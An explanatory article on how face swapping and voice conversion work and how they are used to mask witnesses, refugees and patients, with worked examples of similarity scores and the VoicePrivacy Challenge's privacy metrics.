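# Face swapping and voice conversion: hiding people and impersonating them

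## What face swapping and voice conversion do

Face swapping and voice conversion change who appears to be in a recording. Face swapping replaces the face of the person on screen with a different one, keeping the original expression, head position and lighting. Voice conversion makes recorded speech sound like another speaker while keeping the words. Both now rely on neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of examples. In *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content*, Dehghani and Saberi (2025) list film effects, dubbing and new voices for people who have lost their own among the benign uses of such tools.

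People also use face swapping and voice conversion for masking and impersonation. Masking means replacing a face or voice to conceal who is in the recording, such as a witness, patient or caller. Impersonation means replacing a face or voice so that others mistake the person in the recording for another real person.

Every swap or conversion involves an original person, whom the camera or microphone recorded, and a donor, real or invented, whose face or voice goes into the recording. Research papers usually use the words "source" and "target" instead, but the two fields use them in opposite ways. In *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the source supplies the new face, while in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026), the source speaker is the one whose voice is replaced.

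### Identity and everything else

Both tools treat a recording of a person as a combination of who it is and everything else. For a face, everything else means expression, head position, gaze, lighting, hair and background, which researchers call attributes. For speech it means the words and their timing and, in many systems, the melody and emotion of the delivery. The tool separates identity from attributes, drops the original person's identity, and rebuilds the picture or sound with the donor's. The face-swapping framework *MotionSwap* (2025) treats this as two aims, which come down to:

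id(result) ≈ id(donor)

attr(result) ≈ attr(original recording)

These tools never separate identity from content perfectly. A speaker's pitch and rhythm carry meaning and also help listeners recognise the speaker, so, as King explains, identity and content are hard to separate using sound alone. Face swaps also keep traces of the original person. Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026), in *MYSTIQUE*, a face-swapping method from two American universities and Netflix, measured how closely the jawline in a finished swap followed the original person's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a copy). Six of the eight earlier methods they compared scored between 0.78 and 0.95. Most face swaps also leave hair, body and clothes unchanged, and voice conversion keeps the speaker's turns of phrase, which may be enough for a colleague to recognise the speaker.

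### Measuring whether two faces or voices match

To replace an identity, or to check that the replacement worked, software needs identity in numerical form. An identity embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a recognition network computes from a face or a stretch of speech. Developers train the network so that recordings of one person give lists that lie close together and recordings of different people give lists that lie further apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It treats each list as an arrow from a common starting point and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

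cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is what you get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The bottom is the lengths of the two arrows multiplied together. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

In a simplified example, each embedding has only three numbers. One photo of a witness gives (4, 3, 0) and another gives (3, 4, 0). Both embeddings have length √(16 + 9) = 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12 + 0)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and software would treat the photos as the same person. An editor then swaps an invented face, with the embedding (0, 4, 3), onto the first photo, and the finished picture gives (0, 3, 4). Its similarity to the invented face is (0 + 12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and its similarity to the witness's first photo is (0 + 9 + 0)/25 = 0.36. A recogniser that declares a match above 0.6,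 say, would match the picture to the invented face but not to the witness.

Cheng and colleagues tested their method and eight earlier ones on 240 pairs of people, using a face recognition network to score how closely each result matched 24 photos of the donor. A genuine photo of the donor scored 0.677. The methods scored between 0.394 and 0.715, and the highest, InSwapper, scored above the genuine photo. Yet InSwapper keeps most of the original person's jawline, and human raters judged the new method's pictures more like the donor than InSwapper's in 98% of trials. Recognition networks respond little to the shape of a face, and scores are inflated for any swapping method trained against the same network.

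When a face swap is used to hide someone, people may still recognise her even if software does not. According to *PerFace* (2025), a study of how similar faces look to people, viewers may believe that an original face and its swapped version belong to one person even where their embeddings indicate two different people. A low similarity score is therefore good evidence that a recogniser will miss a witness, but weaker evidence that her brother will fail to recognise her.

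### One interview, two donors

Suppose a journalist films a ministry clerk who says she saw a contractor hand envelopes of cash to her superiors. The clerk asks the journalist to hide her identity.

In the masking run, the journalist gives the software the file and an invented donor, which combines a generated face meant to match nobody with a voice blended from several speakers. The output keeps the clerk's words, her pauses and her glances at the door. The journalist has to convert the clerk's speech but not the questions, which is awkward where the two talk at once. According to *Target speaker anonymization in multi-speaker recordings* (2025), earlier work on masking conversations had offered a practical solution only for recordings without overlapping speech. The broadcaster then shows the interview with a caption telling viewers about the disguise.

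In the impersonation run, somebody else gets hold of the undisguised file and loads it into the same software, with the deputy minister as donor. Press photographs supply the face. The voice takes little more: Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Speech Content Factorization*, convert speech to a new donor's voice from only a few seconds of that donor's speech. The clip goes online without a caption. Viewers now see the deputy minister describe bribery in the ministry from the inside. The words are the same, but a clerk's testimony has become an official's admission. (A fraudster would more likely film himself reading a script. The software's task would be the same.)

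Both runs use the same recording, program and steps. They also reduce similarity to the clerk by roughly the same amount, so the impersonation run incidentally hides the clerk too. The runs differ in the donor and in what the audience learns about the alteration.

The example is simplified, but researchers have in effect made this change of donor. Muletta, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer*, turned XTTSv2, a voice-cloning model trained on 27,000 hours of speech, into a masking tool without retraining it. Cloning a voice takes a sample of one person, but they supplied samples from ten speakers, which the model merged into a composite voice. A speaker recogniser then performed close to chance at linking the masked speech to its speaker, although they left attackers who know the method to future work. Muştu and Ekenel (2025), in *Assessing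 the Use of Face Swapping Methods as Face Anonymizers in Videos*, used existing face-swapping methods to mask people on video and found that they hid identities effectively and kept the face steady from frame to frame. *FLUID* (2025), which proposes a way of masking faces without a donor, raises the converse worry that any masking tool that takes a donor's identity as an input will also accept a real person's.

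A disguise can use a real donor and still be masking rather than impersonation. King, however, classes some voice-masking systems as performing impersonation because they pick a real individual from a database as the new voice. For the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), director David France filmed people fleeing the persecution of gay men and other sexual minorities in Chechnya, and disguised 23 of them with the faces of real volunteers. Gramigna (2024) recounts in *Preserving Anonymity* that a caption at the start announces the disguise and a faint halo marks each altered face. This is masking, because viewers have no reason to mistake a refugee for a volunteer. If a film uses an invented donor without any notice, viewers will assume that they are looking at the speaker's real face.

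### Dual use

Policy writers call a technology with both helpful and harmful uses "dual-use", but the term has several meanings. In European Union export law, it covers goods and software with both civilian and military applications. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting dangerous AI abilities, notes that the term has no standard definition for AI and borrows one whose examples include chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Neither meaning fits a tool that can hide a witness's identity or impersonate an official.

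Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed researchers in language technology and received 48 complete responses. They then defined dual use, in *Thorny Roses*, as the malicious reuse of work that its makers developed without harmful intent. This definition only partly fits face swapping, which has also gone from harmful origins to harmless uses.

In its widest sense, "dual use" covers any technology that people could use for good or bad purposes. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the mere possibility of bad use is too weak a test, and suggests requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. The objection is fair, since a kitchen knife would pass the weak test. For face swapping and voice conversion, a more useful meaning is that the same tool can either mask a person or impersonate one, with only the donor changed. Whether the harm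 is large is then a separate question that needs evidence.

### What the word "deepfake" lumps together

News and fraud reports often call all of this "deepfakes". The word first referred to face swaps, in 2017, but has since spread to a wide range of techniques, some of which don't use deep learning (Frick, Bunzel and Graner, 2025, *Seeing is No Longer Believing*). The main techniques differ in their inputs and in how much of a real performance they preserve.

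| Technique | What goes in | What is new in the result | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swapping | A recording of the original person; the donor's face | Facial identity | Expression, pose, lighting, speech |
| Voice conversion | Recorded speech; the donor's voice | The sound of the voice | Words, usually timing |
| Facial reenactment | Pictures of one person; another person's performance | Expression and movement | The pictured person's identity |
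| Lip-syncing | Video of a person; different audio | Mouth movements | Identity and the rest of the picture |
| Text-to-speech cloning | Typed text; a sample of a voice | The whole utterance | The sound of the sampled voice |
| Fully generated video | A written description, sometimes a picture | Everything | At most a likeness |

An impersonator can use any technique in the table, but only face swapping and voice conversion suit masking a witness. They keep a real person's performance while changing the face or voice, so they also need someone to perform. Lip-syncing keeps the identity the witness needs to hide. Text-to-speech could read out a transcript of her words, but her delivery would be lost, and fully generated video wouldn't show her at all. Because impersonators can use all of these techniques, a count of "deepfake" frauds gives little information about how often criminals use face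 swapping or voice conversion.

The uses of these programs are easier to tell apart than the programs themselves. King describes how voice conversion and text-to-speech have come to use nearly the same components, and some systems do both. XTTSv2, which Muletta and colleagues turned into a masking tool, was designed to clone voices for text-to-speech.

### Where the tools came from

Voice conversion is older than face swapping. Researchers have worked on it since the 1980s, at first to give speech synthesisers a wider choice of voices. Early systems had to be trained on recordings of both speakers reading the same sentences, and that requirement alone ruled out most covert use.

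Automatic face replacement grew partly out of privacy research. *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, by Newton, Sweeney and Malin, describes an algorithm meant to let organisations share surveillance video without exposing passers-by to face recognition. It kept many features of each face but altered it enough that software could no longer reliably recognise it. Around the same time, in 2004, Blanz and colleagues replaced faces in photographs using a three-dimensional face model, so that people could try on hairstyles. A user had to help align the model by hand.

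Bitouk, Kumar and colleagues (2008) automated face replacement in *Face Swapping*. They had in mind the privacy of the many people whom services such as Google Street View photograph without asking. Their system found each face in a picture, searched a library of about 33,000 faces for ones with a similar pose, lighting and skin colour, adjusted the best candidates and blended one in. In a user study, people judged the replaced faces to be real almost as often as the real ones. The library came from Flickr and Yahoo Images, so the replacement faces also belonged to real people.

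Face swapping became famous through pornography. In 2017 an anonymous user of the discussion site Reddit, whose screen name gave deepfakes their name, posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. By 2019, according to a report by the company Deeptrace, 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. Li and colleagues explain that the original code trained one network to encode both people's faces and a separate network to redraw each of them, so it had to be trained again for every new pair. Later methods removed that requirement.

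Gramigna, a semiotician, argues that this origin still shapes how people define the technology. The *Oxford English Dictionary* describes a deepfake as "typically used maliciously or to spread false information", a definition that makes deception part of the meaning and hardly fits a disguise that viewers are told about. Gramigna proposes "digital camouflage" for the protective use and calls it an unwritten chapter in the history of deepfakes. That description fits public debate better than engineering, since Newton and Bitouk were considering masking years before the word "deepfake" existed. Gramigna's case also rests on a single film. France wanted disguises that the refugees' own mothers would not see through, but the experiment Gramigna describes measured how unsettling viewers found the altered faces, not whether anyone could still recognise the people behind them.

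## Hiding a face by swapping it

Software swaps a face in a video one frame at a time, treating each frame as a still picture. In a ten-minute interview with a ministry clerk, filmed at 25 frames per second, it has to replace her face 15,000 times, and one missed frame may be enough to identify her.

### From frame to disguised frame

Programs differ in detail, but most go through six steps.

1. A detector network finds the face and marks a few points on it, such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.
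2. The software rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these points fall in standard positions. Muştu and Ekenel also resized each face to 224 by 224 pixels to suit the swapping methods they tested.
3. A recognition network computes the donor's identity embedding. One photo is enough, and the software needs to do this only once per video.
4. An encoder, a network that compresses a picture into numbers, records the clerk's expression, head position, gaze and lighting.
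5. A generator network draws a face that combines the donor's embedding with the clerk's attributes.
6. The software reverses the rotation and scaling and blends the new face into the frame.

The last step uses a mask M, which is 1 inside the face, 0 outside it and somewhere in between along the edge:

result = M × generated face + (1 − M) × original frame

Everything outside the mask, usually including the hair and neck, still comes from the footage of the clerk.

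Detection errors are the most dangerous, because they leave the real face on screen. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2022), who built the open-source masking tool DeepPrivacy2, warn that no such tool can guarantee anonymity without human supervision. When they ran it on low-resolution photographs of pedestrians, its three detectors together found nobody in 10% of the pictures. Errors in drawing the face tend to show up as flicker, since a generator that handles each frame separately may draw a slightly different person each time. A swap reduces flicker by using the same donor throughout. DeepPrivacy2 has no donor, so it tracks each person's position from frame to frame to keep the same invented face.

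### What the generator learns

Developers can't give the generator a correct picture to match, because nobody has a photograph of the donor sitting in the clerk's chair with the clerk's expression. They score its attempts with loss functions, formulas whose value rises as the result gets worse. *CFA-Net* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2021), a masking method from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses a typical combination. Here x is the picture that supplies the attributes, y is the picture that supplies the identity, and g is the generated picture.

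The identity loss compares embeddings from a recognition network R:

L_id = 1 − cos(R(g), R(y))

It is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way, and 0.3 when their similarity is 0.7.

The reconstruction loss applies when x and y are two photos of the same person. Putting a woman's face onto another photo of herself should change nothing, so here x is the right answer, and the loss is the average difference between the pixels:

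L_rec = average of |g − x|

When x and y show different people, an attribute loss takes over. A further network, D, compares small random patches of the two pictures and gives a score near 1 if they look alike:

L_attr = −log D(patches of g, patches of x)

Ma and colleagues add an adversarial loss, L_adv, which rises when another network can tell the generated picture from a real photo. Systems that train a generator in this kind of contest are called generative adversarial networks, or GANs. The generator's total score is a weighted sum:

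L = w₁L_id + w₂L_rec + w₃L_attr + w₄L_adv

The developers choose the weights, and the aims can conflict. The identity loss pushes the result towards the donor's eyes, while the attribute loss pushes it towards the clerk's narrowed ones. Weighting identity more heavily gives a closer match to the donor but may lose some of the clerk's expression.

In *Face Anonymization Made Simple* (FAMS), Kung, Varanka and colleagues (2024) object to having to strike this balance. They also distrust the identity loss itself. They show cases where ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, places two photos of one person further apart than photos of two different people because the pose, expression or lighting differs. They instead take two photos of one person and use an existing face swapper to put a stranger's face on the second. The model is trained to undo the swap, with the first photo as its guide.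 Because the untouched second photo is the right answer, a single loss, the mean squared error, is enough.

### Where the new face comes from

The simplest way to get a new face is to use a real person's, but Ma and colleagues warn that a direct swap may harm that person and cause ethical and legal problems. The risk passes to the donor because the identity loss trains the model to make pictures that recognition software matches to them. If the clerk wore a volunteer's face, her superiors could search for it and find the volunteer.

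Ma and colleagues avoid donors by moving the original person's embedding to a new position. They scale every embedding to length 1 and pick a new one, z′, far enough from the original, z:

cos(z′, z) < cos θ

The angle θ depends on the recogniser the disguise has to defeat. Ma and colleagues used one that declared a match above a similarity of 0.36, which corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees. At that threshold, it wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a thousand. Many directions satisfy the condition, so the clerk could choose among several faces. Ma and colleagues also want the new face to be far from everyone else's in the database. But the formula guarantees distance only from the clerk's face, and checking the new face against other people protects only those whose photos the developers have.

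Muştu and Ekenel use ordinary face swapping, but the donor is a computer-generated face chosen at random from a set of 5,000. This keeps the advantage of a fixed identity without needing a volunteer's face, although a generated face can still happen to resemble someone.

DeepPrivacy2 takes a different route, called inpainting. It deletes the face and asks a generator to fill the hole. If K is 1 for the pixels to keep and 0 for the pixels to replace, then:

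result = K × original + (1 − K) × G(K × original, K, z)

The generator G receives the surroundings, the shape of the hole and some random numbers z, but never the deleted pixels. Hukkelås and Lindseth therefore argue that inpainting protects privacy better than methods that transform the original face. Whatever lies outside the hole can still identify someone, so the tool can replace whole bodies too. On the pedestrian photographs, replacing whole bodies cut a recognition program's rate of correct first guesses from 94.4% to 44.7%, about the same as blacking people out (45.5%). The two lower figures include the pictures in which the detectors missed the person.

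Inpainting's main drawback is that it loses the original facial expression, because the generator has to invent one. The surroundings also influence what kind of person it generates. DeepPrivacy2 tends to draw a baseball player on a baseball field, for example, which limits the range of people it produces for any one scene.

FAMS starts from the original face and pushes away from it. It is a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing random noise step by step. Two sets of numbers tell it whose face to draw: a summary of the picture, Z, and a more detailed internal state, S. FAMS changes both, using a strength setting d:

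Z′ = (1 − d) × Z

S′ = (1 − d) × S(with identity) + d × S(without identity)

At d = 0 nothing changes. At d = 1 the original identity drops out of both formulas. At d = 1.4, Z′ becomes −0.4 × Z, and S′ moves past the neutral state, away from the original person, so the face takes on the opposite of her most distinctive features.

Kung and colleagues tested FAMS on 1,000 celebrity portraits and 1,000 photos from Flickr, using a face recogniser to search for the original of each masked face. At d = 1.2, the recogniser found the original for 5.3% of the celebrities and 9.8% of the Flickr faces. At d = 1.4, the rates fell to 0.8% and 3.9%, but expressions changed more. Many of the people it still identified were infants or Asian, groups with few examples in the training photos, so protection can be poor for some people even when the average identification rate is low. FAMS also works as an ordinary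 face swapper if the user adds a second photo.

The same group's next method needs no training of its own. Kung, Varanka and colleagues (2025), in *NullFace*, use Stable Diffusion, a ready-made image generator. They first work backwards from the photo to the noise from which the generator could have produced it. This noise preserves the layout of the picture, including pose and gaze. The generator then redraws the photo while a negative copy of the person's own embedding, −λ × e, steers it. At each step it makes two predictions of the noise to remove, one with the negative embedding and one with no identity at all, and combines them:

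prediction = P(no identity) + s × [P(−λ × e) − P(no identity)]

In the main tests λ was 1 and s was 10. Higher values of s hid people better, but at 20 the pictures looked less real.

Kung and colleagues compared NullFace with FAMS and DeepPrivacy2 on almost 10,000 photos, using two recognisers that had played no part in the masking. AdaFace re-identified 0.3% of the Flickr faces after NullFace, 1.9% after DeepPrivacy2 and 14.2% after FAMS. FaceNet re-identified only 5.6% of the FAMS faces, less than half AdaFace's rate, so a re-identification rate means little unless the recogniser is named.

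### Six methods on 1,000 videos

Muştu and Ekenel compared six methods of hiding faces in video. They used the first 64 frames of each of 1,000 clips, showing 889 people, from FaceForensics++, a public collection of face videos. Four of the methods were face swappers: SimSwap, FaceDancer, E4S and REFace. For these, each clip got one invented donor. The other two, G²Face and FAMS, were masking methods that need no donor.

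The hiding was tested by using the masked videos to search a database of ArcFace embeddings of the 889 original people. Random guessing would find the right person about 0.1% of the time.

| Method | Right person found | Mean similarity to original person | Identity change between frames | Shift in facial points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFace | 2.3% | 0.08 | 0.54 | 50.0 |
| E4S | 6.8% | 0.14 | 0.38 | 72.0 |
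| G²Face | 7.5% | 0.11 | 1.10 | 49.5 |
| SimSwap | 14.1% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 28.4 |
| FaceDancer | 43.5% | 0.27 | 0.20 | 32.3 |
| FAMS | 98.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 23.7 |
| Unaltered video | – | – | 0.24 | – |

Lower is better in the first two columns of figures. The third column gives the distance between embeddings of neighbouring frames, so a high figure means the face seems to change identity from frame to frame. The last column measures how far 68 points on the face moved from their original positions, which is a rough guide to how much expression was lost.

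The methods that hid people best also distorted them most. REFace left visible faults around the mouth and eyes, and E4S changed the structure of the face from frame to frame. Videos made with SimSwap and FaceDancer were the steadiest, even steadier than the unaltered videos, perhaps because a single still photo supplied the identity. They also came closest to real footage on a measure of overall video quality.

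Muştu and Ekenel conclude that SimSwap and FaceDancer offer the best compromise, but SimSwap is the better choice for a witness. FaceDancer was about as steady but left three times as many people identifiable. Even SimSwap would be risky. If the clerk's ministry kept photos of about 900 employees, a search that succeeds one time in seven would be a serious threat to her.

A masked face can score below the match threshold and still be identified in a database search, because the search looks for the closest face, whether or not it passes the threshold. FaceDancer's mean similarity of 0.27 is well below the threshold of 0.36 that Ma and colleagues used with their recogniser. Suppose, for illustration, that strangers' similarity scores form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The best score among 888 strangers would then typically be about 0.25. The original would usually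 rank first for a masked clip that scores 0.27 against it, but almost never for one that scores 0.20. An average of 0.27 covers clips of both kinds, so a search that finds a little under half of them is not surprising.

FAMS failed on nearly everyone in Muştu and Ekenel's test, but in its developers' tests recognisers identified at most about one person in seven. Muştu and Ekenel suspect the resolution of the input pictures was the cause. They used faces 224 pixels wide, whereas Kung and colleagues had trained the model to produce pictures 512 pixels wide. The strength setting may also matter, but Muştu and Ekenel don't report the one they used. Their result is better evidence that a masking tool can fail badly in conditions its developers didn't have in mind than that FAMS always fails.

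The test was harsh in that the database held embeddings from the same videos that the researchers had masked, with the same lighting and poses, whereas a real pursuer would probably have other photos. But it was also lenient, because they used an ordinary recogniser and an attacker can train one on swapped faces.

### Real donors in a documentary

The makers of *Welcome to Chechnya* used real people as face donors and asked for their consent. According to HPA's article *Welcome to Chechnya*, director David France recruited 23 LGBTQ activists in New York, though Daily Times gives the number as 22. Visual effects supervisor Ryan Laney told VFX Voice, in *Unveiling the truth about the LGBTQ purge in Welcome to Chechnya*, that his team looked for donors whose jawlines and build matched those of the refugees and filmed them with nine cameras.

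The software needed a wide range of footage of the donors' faces. In Screen Daily, Laney describes filming them making set movements under different lighting and from different angles. They also spoke a sentence designed to capture the lip shapes of speech, in both happy and sad moods. This range mattered because the crew had shot the refugees on phones and small cameras that were easy to conceal. An artist then checked every frame, but as an ethical rule the team allowed only technical corrections, such as fixes to tracking, colour and lighting.

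*Welcome to Chechnya* opens with the caption "For their safety, people fleeing for their lives have been digitally disguised" (befores & afters, 2021). The filmmakers called the halo around each replaced face "the tell". It seems to have worked for The Conversation's reviewer, who could tell which activists were showing their own faces (*Welcome to Chechnya, screening at the Melbourne International Film Festival*).

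The film kept the refugees' expressions well enough for audiences to respond to them. The filmmakers told VFX Voice that in tests the disguised faces scored slightly higher for empathy than an uncovered face. But the new faces look unnaturally smooth, and other voices replaced the refugees' own. Matching the jawlines made the composite look more natural, but it also left a feature that a relative might recognize.

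### Patients on camera

Doctors and medical researchers want to mask faces so they can share recordings without identifying the patients, but the face often contains the medical evidence.

For *How Can Research on Artificial Empathy Be Enhanced by Applying Deepfakes?* (2022), Yang, Rahmanti and colleagues filmed dermatology consultations at two hospitals in Taipei. They recruited 348 patients and four doctors, and had videos of 327 patients after discarding damaged recordings. Software classified the emotions on patients' and doctors' faces, as a first step towards a system that would prompt doctors to respond with more empathy. They could publish the results but not the videos, and proposed face swapping as a way to share the footage.

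Yang and colleagues included the face swap only as an illustration, and all their emotion results came from the original faces. They did not test whether the swap hid the patients or whether the software would detect the same emotions afterwards. The tool they chose animates a still picture with the movements from a video. This is facial reenactment rather than face swapping, so it would not by itself put the new face back into the consultation room.

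Dermatologists also need masking to preserve the appearance of the skin. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Current Landscape of Generative Adversarial Networks for Facial Deidentification in Dermatology*, reviewed 18 studies of GAN-based masking. They rated skin colour as fully preserved in only three and skin texture in none. They then tried two of the best available tools on photographs of skin diseases. With the first, redness and pigmentation disappeared when the patient's photo supplied the attributes. When the photo supplied the identity instead, they appeared without enough detail, and keeping the patient's identity defeats the purpose of masking. The second tool preserved the skin on the forehead but did badly on the middle and lower face.

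A face-swapping network may remove a rash along with the person's identity, because it is trained to keep only features such as expression, pose and lighting. NullFace lets the user mark an area to preserve. Kung and colleagues demonstrate the feature by keeping the acne on a patient's cheeks while changing the rest of the face. They present this as an example rather than a clinical test, and the method can't hide the patient's identity if the preserved area contains a recognisable birthmark.

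Celona, Bianco and Schettini (2026), in *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism*, try to keep more of the whole face. They start from DeepPrivacy, the predecessor of DeepPrivacy2, which guides its generator with only seven points on the head and shoulders. They replace these with 68 points on the face, then transfer the original shading and adjust the skin colour to match. An emotion classifier gave the masked and original faces the same label in 75% of cases, the best result among the nine methods they compared. DeepPrivacy scored 53% and DeepPrivacy2 51%.

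The masked faces were slightly less private, with a mean similarity of 0.21 to the originals, against 0.17 for DeepPrivacy2. The colour correction is also inadequate for dermatology, because it matches the average and spread of colour across the face. This can restore a patient's general skin tone but can't put a red patch back in the right place.

If a doctor follows a patient over months and the patient gets a new face at each visit, software may mistake the change of face for a change of mood. Keeping a list of which invented face belongs to whom would solve this, but anyone who stole the list could identify every patient. In the master's thesis *Preserving Video Utility via Consistent Subject- and Key-derived Pseudonyms* (Delft University of Technology, 2026), van Hoorn instead computes the invented face from the patient's embedding and a secret key. The same person and key should always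 give the same face, so no list is needed. A face swapper then puts the face into the video.

Van Hoorn trains the network with one loss for each requirement: the invented face should differ from the patient's, stay the same across photos of that patient, change with the key and differ between patients. The network learned to meet these requirements fairly well, but the swap undid some of it. On a scale where 100 means complete separation between original and masked faces and 50 means none, pasting the invented face over the patient's scored 99.9. Swapping it in scored 78.4, better than DeepPrivacy2's 62.5. The swap also made the faces less consistent. On a similar scale, the swapped faces scored 92.1 for staying the same person within a video but only 64.9 across separate videos, where unaltered footage scored 88.0.

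How useful the swapped videos remained depended on the task. On 92 clips of people doing things such as brushing their teeth or putting on lipstick, an action-recognition program was right 90.2% of the time after the swap, compared with 91.3% before it. Pasting the face in cut this to 68.5%, because the paste covered details around the eyes and lips. Emotion recognition was much less accurate. On 624 clips of actors expressing seven emotions, the swapped videos scored highest among the masked versions, but the program recognised each emotion only 24% of the time on average, compared with about 14% for guessing. When DeepPrivacy2 was used to mask the faces, the program labelled every clip as happy.

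## Hiding a voice by converting it

Swapping the clerk's face leaves her voice unchanged. Her colleagues may know it well, and a speaker recogniser can compare the interview with any other recording of her, so her voice needs masking too.

### Taking speech apart and rebuilding it

Most voice conversion systems work in similar steps. The version below is one of six reference systems that Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, their analysis of a contest for voice-masking tools.

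1. A speech recognition network turns each short slice of the recording into 256 numbers that represent the sound the clerk is making. These are the content features.
2. A pitch tracker measures how fast her vocal cords vibrate from moment to moment, which gives a curve of the melody of her speech.
3. A speaker recogniser computes her identity embedding, in this case 512 numbers.
4. The software replaces her embedding with a donor's. Researchers call the donor a pseudo-speaker, because it need not be a real person.
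5. A synthesiser network, G, generates new sound:

new speech = G(content features, pitch curve, donor's embedding)

Step 4 removes the clerk's embedding, but the content features and the pitch curve still come from her. Two people pronounce the same vowel slightly differently, and the content features can record the difference. Several newer systems therefore use vector quantisation, which replaces each set of feature values with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so that small personal differences disappear.

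Some systems don't use a separate embedding. One kind replaces each slice of the clerk's speech with the average of the four most similar slices from the donor's recordings. Another uses a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into a sequence of codes. A language model receives codes for what the clerk says and a sample of codes from the donor's speech, then generates codes for the donor saying the same thing.

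### Shifting frequencies or reading out a transcript

A simpler disguise shifts the frequencies of a voice without separating identity from content. The reference system B2 moves the formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish one vowel from another. It expresses each formant's frequency as an angle φ between 0 and π and raises the angle to a power:

φ′ = φ^α

For each utterance, the software picks α at random between 0.5 and 0.9. In a recording with 16,000 samples a second, an angle of 1 radian corresponds to about 2,500 Hz. If α is 0.7, a formant at 1,270 Hz moves up to about 1,570 Hz, and one at 3,820 Hz moves down to about 3,380 Hz. The method needs no training data, but the clerk's timing and melody remain, as does the way her formants move from one sound to the next.

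The opposite approach keeps only the words. A team from Johns Hopkins University used the speech recogniser Whisper to transcribe what each person said, and a text-to-speech program then read the transcript aloud in another voice. A transcript preserves almost nothing of the clerk's voice, but it also loses her hesitations and distress. If Whisper mishears a contractor's name, the new voice will say the wrong name with no audible sign of the mistake.

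### A game between a user and an attacker

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, which research groups in France, Germany, Japan and elsewhere have run since 2020, tests how well voice anonymization systems work. In the third edition, in 2024, 13 teams entered 36 systems. Each system had to hide the speaker's identity while keeping the words and the emotion.

The organisers treat masking as a game between a user and an attacker. The user publishes masked recordings for others to transcribe or analyse for emotion. The attacker has ordinary recordings of some known people and tries to work out which masked recordings are theirs. In the clerk's case, the attacker could be a ministry security officer with a recording of a staff meeting.

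The contest assumes a "semi-informed" attacker, who has the same masking tool as the user but doesn't know which donor the tool picked for each recording. The attacker runs about 104,000 utterances from 921 other people through the tool and trains a speaker recogniser to tell these people apart despite the masking. He also masks his recordings of the known people, so that he compares masked speech with masked speech. The recogniser computes the cosine similarity between each known person's embedding and that of each published recording.

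The privacy score is the equal error rate (EER), which can be worked out by hand for a small case. Suppose the attacker has 15 pairs of unmasked recordings. Five pairs have the same speaker in both recordings, with similarity scores of 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.51 and 0.38. The other ten have different speakers, with scores of 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.33, 0.30, 0.25, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The attacker must choose a threshold above which he declares a match.

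| Threshold | Missed matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.42 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.35 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 0.42, so the EER is 20%. Suppose that after masking the same-person scores are 0.55, 0.44, 0.40, 0.31 and 0.22, and the different-person scores are 0.58, 0.50, 0.43, 0.41, 0.37, 0.33, 0.28, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.12. At a threshold of 0.39 the attacker misses two of the five same-person pairs and wrongly accepts four of the ten different-person pairs, so the EER rises to 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

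In a ministry with 900 employees, an EER of 5% would put about 45 innocent people on the attacker's list of suspects, and the clerk would be on it 95% of the time. An EER of 40% would put about 360 innocent people on the list, and the clerk would be on it 60% of the time.

The EER is an average, however, so it can be high even when the tool fails to protect someone. If the highest same-person score in the masked example were 0.95 instead of 0.55, the attacker could identify that speaker with near certainty, and the EER would still be 40%. Tomashenko and colleagues raise the same objection, though they used the EER for the ranking.

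Two further scores measure what survives the masking. The word error rate compares a speech recogniser's transcript with what the person really said:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

For emotion, a classifier labels each clip as neutral, sad, angry or happy. The score, called unweighted average recall, is the share of clips it labels correctly within each emotion, averaged over the four. This keeps the most common emotion from dominating the score. If 70 of 100 clips were neutral, a classifier that called everything neutral would be right 70% of the time but would have an average recall of 25%.

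### What the 2024 systems achieved

On unmasked speech the recogniser had an EER of 4.6%. EERs ranged from 4.5% to 34.3% for the six reference systems and from 5.1% to 49.5% for the 36 entries. The table lists a selection, with codes beginning with B for reference systems and T for entries.

| System | EER | Word error rate | Emotion recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked speech | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71.1% |
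| B2: shifted formants | 4.5% | 10.0% | 53.5% |
| B1: conversion to an average of 100 voices | 6.1% | 2.9% | 42.8% |
| T8-2: conversion by matching slices | 6.9% | 3.1% | 56.7% |
| B3: phonetic transcript, generated voice | 27.3% | 4.4% | 37.6% |
| B5: conversion with rounded content features | 34.3% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| T9: conversion to a blend of voices, with emotion features | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61.0% |
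| T10-2: neural audio codec | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
| T8-5: random mix of T8-1 and T8-2 | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47.1% |
| T8-1: transcript read out by text-to-speech | 49.5% | 3.8% | 30.6% |

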